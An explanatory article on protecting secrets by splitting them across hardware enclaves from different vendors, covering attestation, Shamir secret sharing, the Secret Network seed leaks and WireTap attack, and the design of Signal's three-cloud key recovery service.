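# Splitting secrets across enclaves from different hardware vendors

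## Enclaves, attestation and secret sharing

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that the machine's owner and operating system should not be able to read it. Enclaves let people do sensitive work on machines they do not control. For example, a hospital can process patient records in a commercial cloud, and a messaging service can hold its users' backup keys without its staff seeing them. The protection depends on the chip's vendor, because a design flaw, a leaked signing key or a malicious firmware update at that company can expose enclaves of the same type wherever they run.

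Designers can divide a secret among enclaves from several vendors, so that an attacker who breaks into one gets a fragment that is useless alone. The secret may be a cryptographic key, a user's backup or the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training). These designs combine attestation, which lets a chip prove to a remote party what code it is running, with secret sharing, a mathematical method from 1979 for dividing the secret.

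### What an enclave isolates

An ordinary operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. In a cloud, the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine among many customers, can read the memory of every virtual machine. An enclave is protected from both because the processor encrypts its memory and blocks access from outside. Some enclaves hold a single program, while others, called confidential virtual machines, hold a whole operating system and everything on it.

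*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) is a talk on the chip maker AMD's version, which is designed to keep the customer's data secret and intact even if the cloud runs a malicious hypervisor, attaches malicious devices, misconfigures the machine or starts the customer's software in an altered form. The customer has to trust the cloud only for availability, because whoever owns the machine can always switch it off.

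Enclaves fall short of this ideal in several known ways, which *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sorts into groups. An observer may see which memory addresses a program touches, even when the contents are encrypted, and can sometimes infer the data from the pattern. In a rollback attack, an attacker restores an old copy of the enclave's data, for example to reset a counter of wrong PIN guesses. Other attacks measure power consumption or exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions whose results may turn out not to be needed.

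### Attestation, step by step

Isolation is of no use to a distant client who cannot tell an enclave from an ordinary machine that imitates one. Attestation solves this problem. AMD's chips show the sequence well, and other vendors follow the same outline:

1. As the machine loads the enclave's code, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the code changes. AMD's firmware builds the fingerprint page by page. It hashes the previous value together with the next page of memory and a description of that page, so the final value depends on every page and on their order.
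2. The chip puts this measurement into a report, along with the versions of its own firmware, and signs the report with its attestation key. AMD's chips derive that key from a secret unique to the chip, mixed with the firmware version numbers, so a new firmware version brings a new key.
3. A chain of certificates connects the key to the vendor. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of the individual chip.
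4. The client checks the chain and the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the code it expects, and decides whether the firmware is recent enough. It may also check that the report contains a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report played back.
5. The client releases the secret. Before asking for the report, the enclave generated a fresh pair of keys and had the chip include a hash of the public one. The client encrypts the secret to that public key, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

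The rules the client applies in step 4 form a key-release policy. A client can also leave the checking to a separate service. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a vendor-neutral Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, therefore distinguishes the "attester", which produces the evidence, from the "verifier", which appraises it, and the "relying party", which acts on the result. In one of its use cases, a manufacturer ships an encrypted machine-learning model inside a device and sends the decryption key only after the device passes attestation.

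A valid report identifies the code by its hash but doesn't show whether the code is any good, so someone has to publish the source, read it and confirm that it produces the same hash. Careless checking can also defeat the scheme. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, for example, enclaves started in debug mode on Amazon's cloud produce reports whose measurements are all zeros, and a client has to reject them. Most of all, the scheme depends on the attestation key staying secret. Someone who extracts one from a chip can sign a report for an unprotected machine, and that report will pass all five steps.

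### Who makes the root of trust and who runs the machines

Every chain of checks ends at a root of trust, which *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) defines as the minimal set of hardware, software and data that a user must trust implicitly because nothing deeper can verify it. For each kind of enclave, it matters who supplies this root and who houses the machines.

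Intel sells two kinds of enclave. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. Intel certifies the chip in both cases, and a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure usually runs it. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, an SGX enclave on the same machine signs the TDX reports, so anyone who steals that enclave's signing key can forge TDX reports.

AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines, has been available since the third generation of EPYC server processors in 2021. AMD, the vendor, supplies the root of trust, while operators such as Google and Amazon run the machines. A customer who rents such a machine from Amazon still checks its attestation report against AMD's root certificates, as AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* instructs.

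Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs the Nitro system and owns the data centres where Nitro Enclaves run. The Nitro hypervisor signs the attestation reports, and AWS issues the certificates from its own certificate authority. A customer gets a root of trust that does not depend on the security of SGX or SEV-SNP, but has to trust one company with both the system's design and its physical custody.

Arm designs the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), and other companies make the chips. CCA creates confidential virtual machines called realms. A key in the chip signs the platform part of a realm's attestation, and a verifier gets the chip's security properties from its manufacturer or another endorser. Two CCA chips from different makers would therefore share Arm's design but not keys. Arm's older TrustZone, as Linaro describes it, offers only one fixed secure area, which typically belongs to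 the platform vendor and cannot accommodate many tenants who distrust each other.

Starting with the H100, NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models. The GPU exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on another vendor's processor, usually Intel's or AMD's, and signs its own attestation report with a key that NVIDIA certifies. Cloud providers and AI companies run the machines. If the model is decrypted on both chips, an attacker who breaks either one can read it, so the second vendor adds a point of failure. Splitting a secret between the vendors would instead remove one, because an attacker would have to break both chips.

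A group of machines with one enclave type and one operator will count here as a trust domain, a single unit that may fail. (Intel uses the same phrase for a TDX virtual machine, which is a different thing.)

### Four adversaries

For the messaging app Signal, Connell and colleagues designed a key-recovery service that splits each key across three types of enclave. They name an insider, a cloud provider and an outside hacker as possible attackers. These correspond to the first three adversaries below, and the fourth is a state.

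*The holder of an exploit* has found a flaw in one vendor's product and can read any enclave of that type they can reach. Splitting a secret across vendors helps most directly against this attacker, provided the other products don't share the flaw.

*The cloud provider* keeps the machines in its own buildings, so its staff can open a server, attach probes or place a small circuit called an interposer between a memory module and its socket. A provider normally has physical access only to its own data centres, so different providers should hold different shares.

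*The dishonest service operator* is the organisation that deploys the service, or an employee of it. It has no physical access to the machines, but it can start and stop them and change their software. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that splitting users' keys across ordinary virtual machines in several clouds does not stop this adversary. The developer still administers every machine, so anyone who steals the developer's credentials can collect every share. Enclaves reduce the risk because clients can see from the attestation when the code changes, but an operator with the right to publish updates can still hide a backdoor in one, and auditors may miss it.

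*The state* can order a vendor to sign malicious firmware, a cloud provider to admit government technicians and a service operator to change its code. Unlike other adversaries, it can give several such orders at once. Three vendors under one government may therefore be a single point of failure against this adversary, even if their chips have nothing in common.

If a service keeps a key in one type of enclave, adding more machines of that type protects it against power cuts, but one exploit still compromises them all. Dauterman and colleagues make this point about running a whole application inside SGX. Copying the key to enclaves from three vendors weakens secrecy further, because an attacker who previously had to break one particular product can now choose the weakest of three. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Teedao*, a design for long-running services on mixed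 enclaves. Using several vendors improves secrecy only if no single vendor's enclaves hold the whole key.

### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir began from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*, replaced the locks with a polynomial. His scheme divides a secret into n shares such that any k of them recover it, while k-1 leave every possible value of the secret equally likely. This is a k-of-n threshold scheme. (Papers that write t for the number of compromised holders tolerated mean t = k-1.)

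The 2-of-3 case uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

To make the secrecy exact, the scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which only the remainder after division counts. Take the prime 11 and the secret 7. The dealer, meaning whoever divides the secret, picks a random slope between 0 and 10, say 3. The line is

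q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

and the three shares are

- q(1) = 10
- q(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- q(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

Suppose the holders of the shares q(1) = 10 and q(2) = 2 combine them. The slope of the line is 2 - 10 = -8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from q(1) gives the secret, 10 - 3 = 7. Equivalently, the secret is 2·q(1) - q(2) = 20 - 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The other two pairs of shares also recover the secret, with slightly different formulas.

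Suppose an attacker has only the share q(1) = 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if the secret were 1, the slope would have to be 9; and so on up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret from the share. This is true however much computing power the attacker has, unlike in most cryptography, which relies on problems being hard to solve.

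For higher thresholds, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k-1 (a parabola for k = 3) whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Real systems also use far larger primes, since the prime has to exceed the secret. Each share is about as long as the secret, so splitting the weights of a large model directly would take a lot of storage. Designers therefore usually encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file anywhere and split only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long, into shares.

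### Signing, refreshing and computing on shares

Secret sharing protects a secret in storage, but not once it has been rebuilt for use. In Shamir's example, a company's executives carry shares of its signing key on magnetic cards. A machine reads three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. If that machine is an enclave, an attacker who breaks it while it holds the key can steal it, no matter how many vendors' enclaves store the shares.

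Threshold signing uses a split key without reassembling it. Each holder uses its share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough of these into an ordinary signature. With some schemes this takes little more than the arithmetic above. In a BLS signature (named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham), the signer turns the message into an element H of a mathematical group and raises it to the power of the secret key. With the key 7 from the example, the signature is H^7. The first two holders publish H^10 and H^2. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives H^(20-2) = H^18, which equals H^7 in a group where exponents wrap around at 11, so the holders have produced the signature without anyone computing the key. Dauterman and colleagues report that companies that safeguard cryptocurrency already do something similar, splitting a signing key among several tamper-resistant modules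 so that no module ever has all of it. Threshold decryption follows the same principle, with each holder producing a partial decryption of a message.

An attacker who breaks one vendor's enclaves this year and another's next year has two shares. Shamir's remedy, now called share refresh, was to change the polynomial but keep its constant term. In the example, the holders can add to their shares the values of a second line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, which still encode 7 because 2·4 - 1 = 7. An attacker who combines the old first share with the new second one gets 2·10 - 1 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11 and therefore wrong. In practice, each holder contributes a random line and distributes its values to the others, so that nobody knows the total change. Refresh works only if the honest holders erase their old shares, and only if it happens before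 an attacker has k shares from the same period.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) goes further than signing and lets several parties compute almost any function of their secret inputs while learning only the result. Meta has used it with advertisers to measure whether a campaign worked, without either side handing over its data. Addition is easy to do on shares. If a second secret, 2, has the shares 6, 10 and 3, from the line 2 + 4x, each holder adds its two shares, giving 5, 1 and 8. The first two of these give 2·5 - 1 = 9, the sum of 7 and 2. Multiplication is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, so two shares are no longer enough to recover the result. The holders have to exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line. AI models need many of these messages because they consist largely of multiplications.

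### Secrecy against availability

A threshold sets both how many holders an attacker must break and how many the owner can lose and still recover the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period each enclave type has a 10% chance of a break that exposes what it holds and a 10% chance of permanently losing it, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Attacker gets the secret | Owner loses the secret |
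|---|---|---|
| One enclave type | 10% | 10% |
| A full copy in each of three types | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 shares | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 shares | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Copies make loss less likely and theft more likely than with a single enclave, while 3-of-3 shares do the opposite. Only the 2-of-3 scheme reduces both risks, provided each enclave's individual chances of loss and theft are below one half. Shamir recommended the general form, in which any k of n = 2k-1 shares recover the secret, because it survives the loss of k-1 shares and also the theft of k-1.

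The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the tally, so that no two of them could collude. One trustee then lost their private key share. In November 2025, IACR (2025) announced that nobody could recover the result, voided the election and started again with a 2-of-3 threshold. The new threshold tolerates one lost share but allows two trustees to collude. Signal's designers chose to require all three trust domains. They could accept the risk of losing one partly because most users still have the secret on their phones and can make a new backup if a domain fails.

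The table's weakest assumption is that the enclave types fail independently. A 1% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that breaks all three types, raises the attacker's chance against 3-of-3 shares from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, and raising the threshold does not reduce it. Xu and colleagues assume that different enclave types require different exploits. Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to break every domain before anyone notices the first flaw and replaces the affected enclaves. Dauterman and colleagues are more cautious about large systems because few vendors make secure hardware. A service with many trust domains therefore has to use some vendors more than once, and one exploit can then expose several shares.

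## Secret Network: one vendor and one master key

Secret Network is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain. It runs smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that execute when users send them transactions. On most blockchains, anyone can read a contract's inputs and outputs, but Secret Network's users encrypt their transactions, and the nodes decrypt and process them inside Intel SGX enclaves.

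The nodes check one another's work by running the same contracts on the same data, so they all need the same keys. They derive these keys from one master secret, the consensus seed, and every node's enclave holds a complete copy of it. Although the network had many operators, all their enclaves were of one type, and an attacker who extracted the seed from any of them could read every contract. Researchers have obtained a consensus seed twice, once through a flaw in Intel's chips and once, on a test network, with a forged attestation.

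### The seed leak of 2022

In October 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested Secret as part of SGX.fail, a study of how known SGX flaws affected real services. They used ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in some Intel chips that let someone with administrator rights on the machine read data from enclaves. Andrew Miller, a lead researcher, said the team "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network" (The Block, *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

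Anyone who obtains the seed can also decrypt past transactions, because a blockchain keeps them all and lets anyone copy them. According to the researchers' statement in Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*, exposure of the seed would reveal every private transaction since the chain began. The network's developers fixed the vulnerability that November, but the fix could not protect those earlier transactions if someone had already copied the seed. Copying it leaves no trace on the ledger, so nobody could tell whether others had used the flaw first.

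### WireTap and the forged node

On 30 September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, a physical attack on SGX servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment at less than $1,000 and the time needed to extract a key at less than 45 minutes. Against Secret, the attack goes as follows:

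1. The attacker takes a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and fits an interposer to its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the attacker can learn secrets by watching for repeats.
2. From this traffic, the attacker works out the machine's attestation key, which Intel has certified.
3. The attacker uses the key to sign a report claiming that an ordinary program is Secret's genuine code in an SGX enclave. Intel's own verification software accepts the report.
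4. The network takes the program for a new node and encrypts the seed to its public key. The matching private key sits in ordinary memory, so the attacker can decrypt the seed.

The researchers did all this on Secret's test network and received its seed. They also attacked three other networks that used SGX: Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. According to Secret Network, the researchers assured it that they took no confidential data from its main network.

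The 2022 attack read the seed out of a real enclave. WireTap works without breaking any of the network's own enclaves, because the forger can use a key from any server of the affected generation, including one that has never run Secret's software. Adding honest nodes or guarding their data centres better would not have kept the forger out.

The two attacks also differ in how long they leave servers vulnerable. Intel can fix many processor flaws with an update, and a network can then reject machines that lack it. No update repairs the memory encryption that WireTap exploits, so an affected server stays vulnerable for as long as it runs. Intel considers interposer attacks outside the scope of SGX's protection. It repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about a second attack that extended WireTap to servers with newer DDR5 memory.

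### Why open admission made it worse

Intel's exclusion of physical attacks makes some sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The company knows who has the machines, and it has a contract and can sue if a technician tampers with them. Secret had no such arrangement with the people who ran its nodes. Anyone with a suitable machine and a valid attestation could join, so an attacker could buy a server and take it apart at home.

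Attestation could not reveal this to the network. Flashbots, which runs services in enclaves for blockchain traders, explains in *Mind the Gap* that a report gives no evidence of where the processor is. A server in a garage produces the same report as one in a guarded data centre. Flashbots adds that participants in these networks are often pseudonymous and may have no contract with whoever owns the hardware, so they have no other way to find out where it is.

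The WireTap researchers advised networks against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" and said that joining should require further permission. Many blockchain developers found this hard to accept because they had chosen a blockchain for its open participation. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a thread on the Polkadot forum, one participant replied that little had changed, since everyone already knew that physical access defeats SGX. The participant added that enclaves still improve security if somebody controls that access. Another answered that an open network cannot control physical access, and that users of a network of approved providers must again trust those providers.

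Both are right, but about different attackers. An enclave at an approved provider still keeps out a remote hacker and makes theft harder for the provider's staff, but users can no longer ignore who owns the machine. A third participant doubted that approval would be enough, and imagined a delivery company attacking processors on their way to a large customer's data centre. This is hypothetical, but a stolen attestation key could be useful long after the thief has returned the hardware.

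### What the networks changed

Before WireTap became public, version 1.22 of Secret Network's software had already stopped accepting new nodes and limited the network to a list of known ones. It had also replaced the seed in case somebody else had discovered the technique. Secret Network said it had no evidence that anyone had.

A new seed protects only what users write after the change, because anyone with the old seed and a copy of the ledger can still read older transactions. Share refresh works better because a thief with too few shares never had the secret. Each of Secret's nodes held the whole seed, so one successful theft before the change was enough to expose everything written before it.

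For version 1.23, Secret planned to require a network vote to admit new nodes, except for machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which could join without one. The Ritual developer's overview describes this arrangement as in use in 2026. An outsider joining through Azure now needs both a valid Intel attestation and Microsoft's signature confirming that the machine is in its cloud, so forging the Intel attestation is no longer enough.

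These combined requirements apply only when a node joins. Each admitted node still receives the whole seed, and the changes Secret announced included neither a second vendor's enclaves nor a threshold scheme. Secret is now more selective about who holds the key, but a Microsoft employee with an interposer, or a hacker with a new software exploit for Intel's SGX, would still have to break only one node to get it.

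Phala, which sells confidential cloud computing, had restricted access to its master key from the start. Phala (2025) said WireTap had not affected its network's security because an approved group of "gatekeepers" held the key and nobody had joined the group since deployment. It still shut down its SGX machines and moved to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Phala argued that TDX servers used newer memory, which WireTap had not been shown to work on, and were "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail forged TDX attestations too, and its targets included Phala's own dstack software.

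Phala's move therefore replaced one Intel enclave type with another. Adding NVIDIA's GPUs doesn't force an attacker to break both vendors' chips either, since both chips decrypt the customer's data. The gatekeepers' approval is a control on people and doesn't involve a second vendor. Phala did not announce splitting its master key among vendors.

Oasis, another blockchain with private contracts, joined Secret, Phala, NEAR and Nillion in a group called Proof of Cloud. Its members check that one another's servers are in data centres that control physical access. This makes it harder for someone with a machine in a garage to join, but it does not split a key, so an attacker must still break the same number of vendors.

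According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls on its operators or added them afterwards. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions, admitted only listed internet addresses from the start. Marlin describes enrolment in its Oyster service as open, but the service runs on AWS Nitro, where only Amazon can vouch for a machine. With any of these measures, the failure of a single vendor can still leak a key.

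### "Any vendor" and "all vendors"

If Secret had instead accepted nodes with AMD's SEV-SNP alongside its SGX nodes and given the seed to both, the network would have been more reliable but its secrets less safe, as with the full copies in the earlier table. An attacker could have obtained the seed by forging a report from either vendor's hardware.

If the network instead split the seed into two shares, one for Intel enclaves and one for AMD enclaves, the attacker would have to break both kinds of enclave. A network could call either design multi-vendor, but the "any vendor" rule is weaker than using a single vendor, while the "all vendors" rule is much stronger.

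The difference lies in the key-release policy, which the machines in use may not reflect. If the policy accepts AMD reports, an attacker can use a forged one even if no honest operator has ever connected an AMD server. Until the network removes an enclave type from the policy, an attacker can still use it to get in, even if everyone else has stopped using it.

Adding operators makes false results easier to detect but secrets easier to leak. One honest operator can notice a false result when many run the same computation, but one dishonest operator can leak a secret they all hold. WireTap fits this pattern, since Secret Network said the attack threatened data privacy but could not affect anyone's funds.

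An "all vendors" rule is harder to apply to Secret than to a service that only stores keys, because Secret's nodes have to decrypt transactions to run the contracts. If they rebuilt a split seed in one enclave to do so, a break of that enclave would still expose the seed. Secure multi-party computation would avoid rebuilding the seed, but it would be slower and need more network traffic, which is difficult for a network spread around the world.

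A compromise with less overhead would keep the master key split among a committee of enclaves from several vendors. The committee would use its shares to derive a separate key for each contract and period, and would send each node only the keys it needs. One broken node would then expose only the contracts it runs for that period. But the committee would still have to decide which nodes qualify. If it accepted attestation from any single vendor, an attacker who could forge one vendor's attestations could request the contract keys one after another and decrypt the data without obtaining the master key.

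### Intel's retreat from SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would phase out SGX in favour of TDX. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that the forthcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons to include SGX, and that Intel will support existing platforms into the early 2030s. Secret and other networks that depend on SGX have several years to move off it, but until they do, they will not be able to upgrade to Xeons newer than Diamond Rapids.

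The new enclaves cannot directly replace SGX, because a TDX virtual machine includes an operating system. Antipov (2026) notes in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era") that organisations using SGX to verify particular pieces of software will have to reconsider their designs. For a blockchain, that means publishing and auditing a whole system image, since a backdoor in the operating system could now reach the seed.

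On Azure, Microsoft places its own software between a TDX machine and the customer's operating system. Intel's measurement covers this software, but the measurements of the customer's system come from a virtual security chip that the software manages. If Secret moved its Azure nodes to TDX, it would therefore rely on Microsoft for part of the evidence about its own code, as well as for the machines' location.

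To avoid stopping during the changeover, a network would probably run SGX and TDX nodes side by side for a while. If both types received the complete key, an attacker could choose which type to attack. This is the "any vendor" problem with two products from one vendor. Once the last SGX node is gone, the network has to remove SGX from its policy and replace the seed, because somebody may still have a retired server that holds the old seed.

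Even then, Intel would remain the root of trust. On current machines, an SGX enclave signs the TDX attestation reports, so Intel will have to either move that function or keep some form of SGX for internal use. To protect itself from another failure at Intel, a network would have to keep part of its key in a different vendor's enclaves and make the key unusable without that part.

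## Signal's key recovery across three enclave types

The messaging app Signal built Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) on the "all vendors" rule. The service divides each user's secret among Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's Azure cloud, AMD SEV-SNP machines in Google Cloud and Nitro Enclaves at Amazon Web Services, and recovering it requires all three. Unlike Secret Network's nodes, SVR3's servers don't have to compute with the secret, so it can stay divided until the user's phone reassembles it.

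Dauterman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that enclaves from different vendors, in different clouds, could hold encrypted backups. Three of the four researchers then worked with two Signal engineers to build such a system, which Connell and colleagues describe. In March 2025, Signal removed support for the system from its apps' shared code but kept using its older recovery service, which uses only SGX.

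### Protecting a key with a short PIN

Signal wants users who lose their phones to recover their contacts, settings and group memberships, without its own staff being able to read them. It can store an encrypted copy, provided the key survives the loss of the phone. Few people would memorise a strong key, which is about twelve random words long when written out as words. A four-digit PIN is easy to remember, but someone with the encrypted copy can try all 10,000 possible PINs within minutes.

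Making each try slower helps only a little, because the user's phone has to do the same calculation. It helps more to keep part of the key on a machine that counts the guesses and stops answering after a few. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use dedicated security hardware for this. Signal used SGX for its first version, SVR1, which Lund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, describes:

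1. The phone runs the PIN through a deliberately slow function. From the result it derives a login token and one ingredient of a master key.
2. It picks a second ingredient at random and stores it in the enclave, together with the token.
3. It mixes the two ingredients into the master key, which protects the user's data.
4. After a loss, the user types the PIN into a new phone, which recomputes the token. If the token matches, the enclave returns the random ingredient. After, say, five wrong tokens, it refuses.

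This works only as long as SGX keeps the enclave's memory private. Anyone who could read that memory would have every user's token and random ingredient, and could test PINs without a limit. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought this a serious danger. In *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (Cryptography Engineering, 2020), he pointed out that researchers had already extracted SGX attestation keys twice, and that at any time in the previous two years he had known academics who knew of a catastrophic SGX flaw that Intel had not yet patched.

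Green also noted that an attacker doesn't need to break Signal's own enclaves. These enclaves copy their database to new enclaves that pass attestation, to guard against server failures. Someone with an attestation key from any SGX processor and a Signal administrator's credentials could therefore have the whole database copied to a fake enclave. WireTap's forged node later used much the same method against Secret's test network.

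*Does Signal's secure value recovery really work* (2020) raised similar doubts based on a series of recent attacks. One of them, Plundervolt, corrupted an enclave's calculations by changing the processor's voltage.

Signal had also repeatedly prompted users to set a PIN, then blocked the app until they did. Green responded by choosing the simplest PIN the app would accept. If many users did the same, an attacker with even a few guesses would have a fair chance of guessing correctly. A long random passphrase would have protected the user even if SGX failed.

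Lund had already written that Signal hoped to split the recovery secret across other kinds of hardware and other organisations. The next version, SVR2, replaced SVR1, whose code Signal archived in October 2023 as *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)*. Like SVR1, SVR2 ran only on SGX and did not yet split the secret this way, but it introduced the replication system that SVR3 would use in each cloud.

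### One round with three clouds

Signal could not securely split the secret across three copies of SVR1, because every enclave would hold a token made from the same PIN. An attacker who broke the weakest enclave could work out the PIN from its token and use it to get the shares from the other two. The data on any one server must therefore not be enough to test guesses at the PIN.

Password-protected secret sharing (PPSS) is a family of protocols that meet this condition. SVR3 uses one that the cryptographer Stanisław Jarecki and colleagues published in 2016. Their protocol relies on an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). A pseudorandom function turns an input into a random-looking output that depends on a secret key. In an OPRF, a server holds the key and a client holds the input. The client learns the output, and the server learns nothing about the input or the output.

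The small group from the signing example, in which exponents wrap around at 11, can illustrate this. The phone turns the PIN into a group element H. To hide H, the phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends H^4. The enclave has a key for this user, say 6, and returns (H^4)^6 = H^24, which equals H^2. The phone then raises this to the power 3, which cancels the original 4 because 4·3 = 12, or 1 modulo 11. The result is H^6, the same value the enclave would have got by applying its key directly to H. But the enclave received only H^4, which could have come from any PIN.

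To make a backup, the phone goes through these steps:

1. It logs in to Signal's authentication server and opens an encrypted channel to an enclave in each cloud, checking the attestation of all three.
2. Each enclave generates a new OPRF key for this user and starts a counter.
3. The phone evaluates the PIN with each enclave as above and turns the three outputs into three random-looking masks.
4. It splits the secret into three shares and hides each share under one of the masks.

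The masked shares are useless without the masks, and an attacker can compute a mask only with both the PIN and that cloud's OPRF key. To recover the secret, the phone requests one more evaluation from each enclave, recomputes the masks, unmasks the shares and combines them. A wrong PIN gives wrong masks and so the wrong secret. Only the phone can detect this, because each enclave has only answered one blinded request.

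This takes one exchange with each cloud, and the clouds never contact one another. Connell and colleagues chose the protocol largely for that reason. A rival scheme needed less computation, but its servers had to be set up together, so Signal might have had to redeploy all three clouds whenever one needed a security upgrade. Signal would also have had to protect messages between the clouds from its own administrators. In the chosen protocol, each client can set its own threshold without disclosing it to the servers.

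An attacker who steals one cloud's OPRF keys can keep them and wait for a flaw in the next cloud. When a user makes a new backup, every enclave generates a new key and deletes the old one, so the stolen key for that user becomes useless, much as it would after a share refresh. The paper therefore assumes that nobody breaks all three clouds between two key changes. Each change required the user to enter the PIN again, and the designers hoped to automate the process so that it could happen more often.

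If the attacker breaks all three clouds in time, they still have to guess the PIN, but with no limit on the number of guesses. They would find a four-digit PIN immediately but would not be able to guess a long random passphrase. Separately, a future quantum computer could break the OPRF.

### How many guesses an attacker gets

Since the enclaves can't distinguish correct PINs from wrong ones, they count every evaluation. After u evaluations, an enclave deletes the user's OPRF key. A phone that still has the secret can make a new backup, which restarts the count.

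With n clouds, the system allows n·u evaluations for each user. Testing a PIN takes k evaluations, so an attacker gets at most n·u/k guesses, rounded down.

Suppose each of three clouds allows ten evaluations, or 30 in total. If recovery needs all three clouds, as in SVR3, the attacker gets 30/3 = 10 guesses. If any two are enough, the attacker gets 30/2 = 15, for example by making five guesses with each of the three possible pairs. Against a randomly chosen four-digit PIN, ten guesses succeed 0.1% of the time and fifteen succeed 0.15%. Real PINs are easier to guess because people favour dates and patterns.

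Connell and colleagues state this bound even for an attacker who has broken up to k-1 clouds, but their proof assumes that every cloud still enforces its limit, which a broken cloud doesn't. In the 2-of-3 arrangement, an attacker who has stolen one cloud's OPRF key needs only one more evaluation per guess. The other two clouds allow 20 evaluations between them, so the attacker gets 20 guesses rather than 15. In the 3-of-3 arrangement, every guess needs an evaluation from every cloud still intact, so the limit stays at ten even after two clouds are broken.

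Because keys are deleted when guesses run out, a stranger could lock users out by using up their guesses. A phone must therefore first log in to the authentication server, for example with a code sent by text message. That server has no information about the PIN. A malicious server could deny users their backups but could not read them.

### Protecting the guess counter inside each cloud

A rollback attack that resets the counter would defeat the limit. SVR3 prevents the simplest kind, in which someone restores an old copy of the disk, by keeping all its data in the enclave's memory.

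Data in memory is lost when a server crashes, so SVR3's production design has seven servers in each cloud, all holding the same data. The servers have to agree on the counters that limit PIN guesses. Otherwise, as Lund pointed out, a dishonest operator could start 1,000 isolated copies and use ten guesses on each, enough to try all 10,000 four-digit PINs.

A standard protocol called Raft provides this agreement. The servers elect a leader, which writes each request into a numbered log and sends the entry to the others. An entry is final once a majority of the servers have it.

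Raft assumes that servers may crash but never return to an earlier state. Someone with physical access, such as a cloud provider's technician, can break this assumption by using an interposer on the memory bus to restore parts of the leader enclave's memory to an earlier state. The leader could then lose its record of the latest guess and write the next one at the same position in the log. The other servers would accept the new entry because Raft doesn't compare the contents of entries, and the attacker could repeat this without limit. Connell and colleagues added three defences to Raft.

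Signal linked the log entries in a hash chain. Each entry carries a hash of its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so the hash depends on every earlier entry. When a leader with an old copy of its memory sends a new entry, the hash doesn't match the other servers' logs and they reject the entry.

The attacker could still roll back one server and then force an election among servers that had never received the latest entry. SVR3 prevents this by requiring more servers to agree. For m servers, of which an attacker may roll back up to s, the required number, or quorum, is floor((m+s)/2) + 1. With m = 7 and s = 2, the quorum is five. Any two groups of five among the seven servers share at least three, and the attacker can roll back at most two, so at least one shared server still has its record of the guess. Ordinary Raft needs only four of the seven, and two groups of four may share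 just one server, which the attacker could have rolled back. With the larger quorum, each cloud can survive only two crashed servers instead of three.

The third defence is a promise round. In ordinary Raft, a new leader can overwrite entries in other servers' logs. In SVR3, once a quorum has acknowledged an entry, the leader asks the servers to promise never to delete it, and the entry becomes final only when a quorum has promised. This takes one more exchange of messages than ordinary Raft, which WhatsApp's recovery service uses.

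The authors prove that, with these changes, no two servers will ever apply different entries at the same position if an attacker rolls back at most s servers. They don't guarantee that the service keeps running during such an attack.

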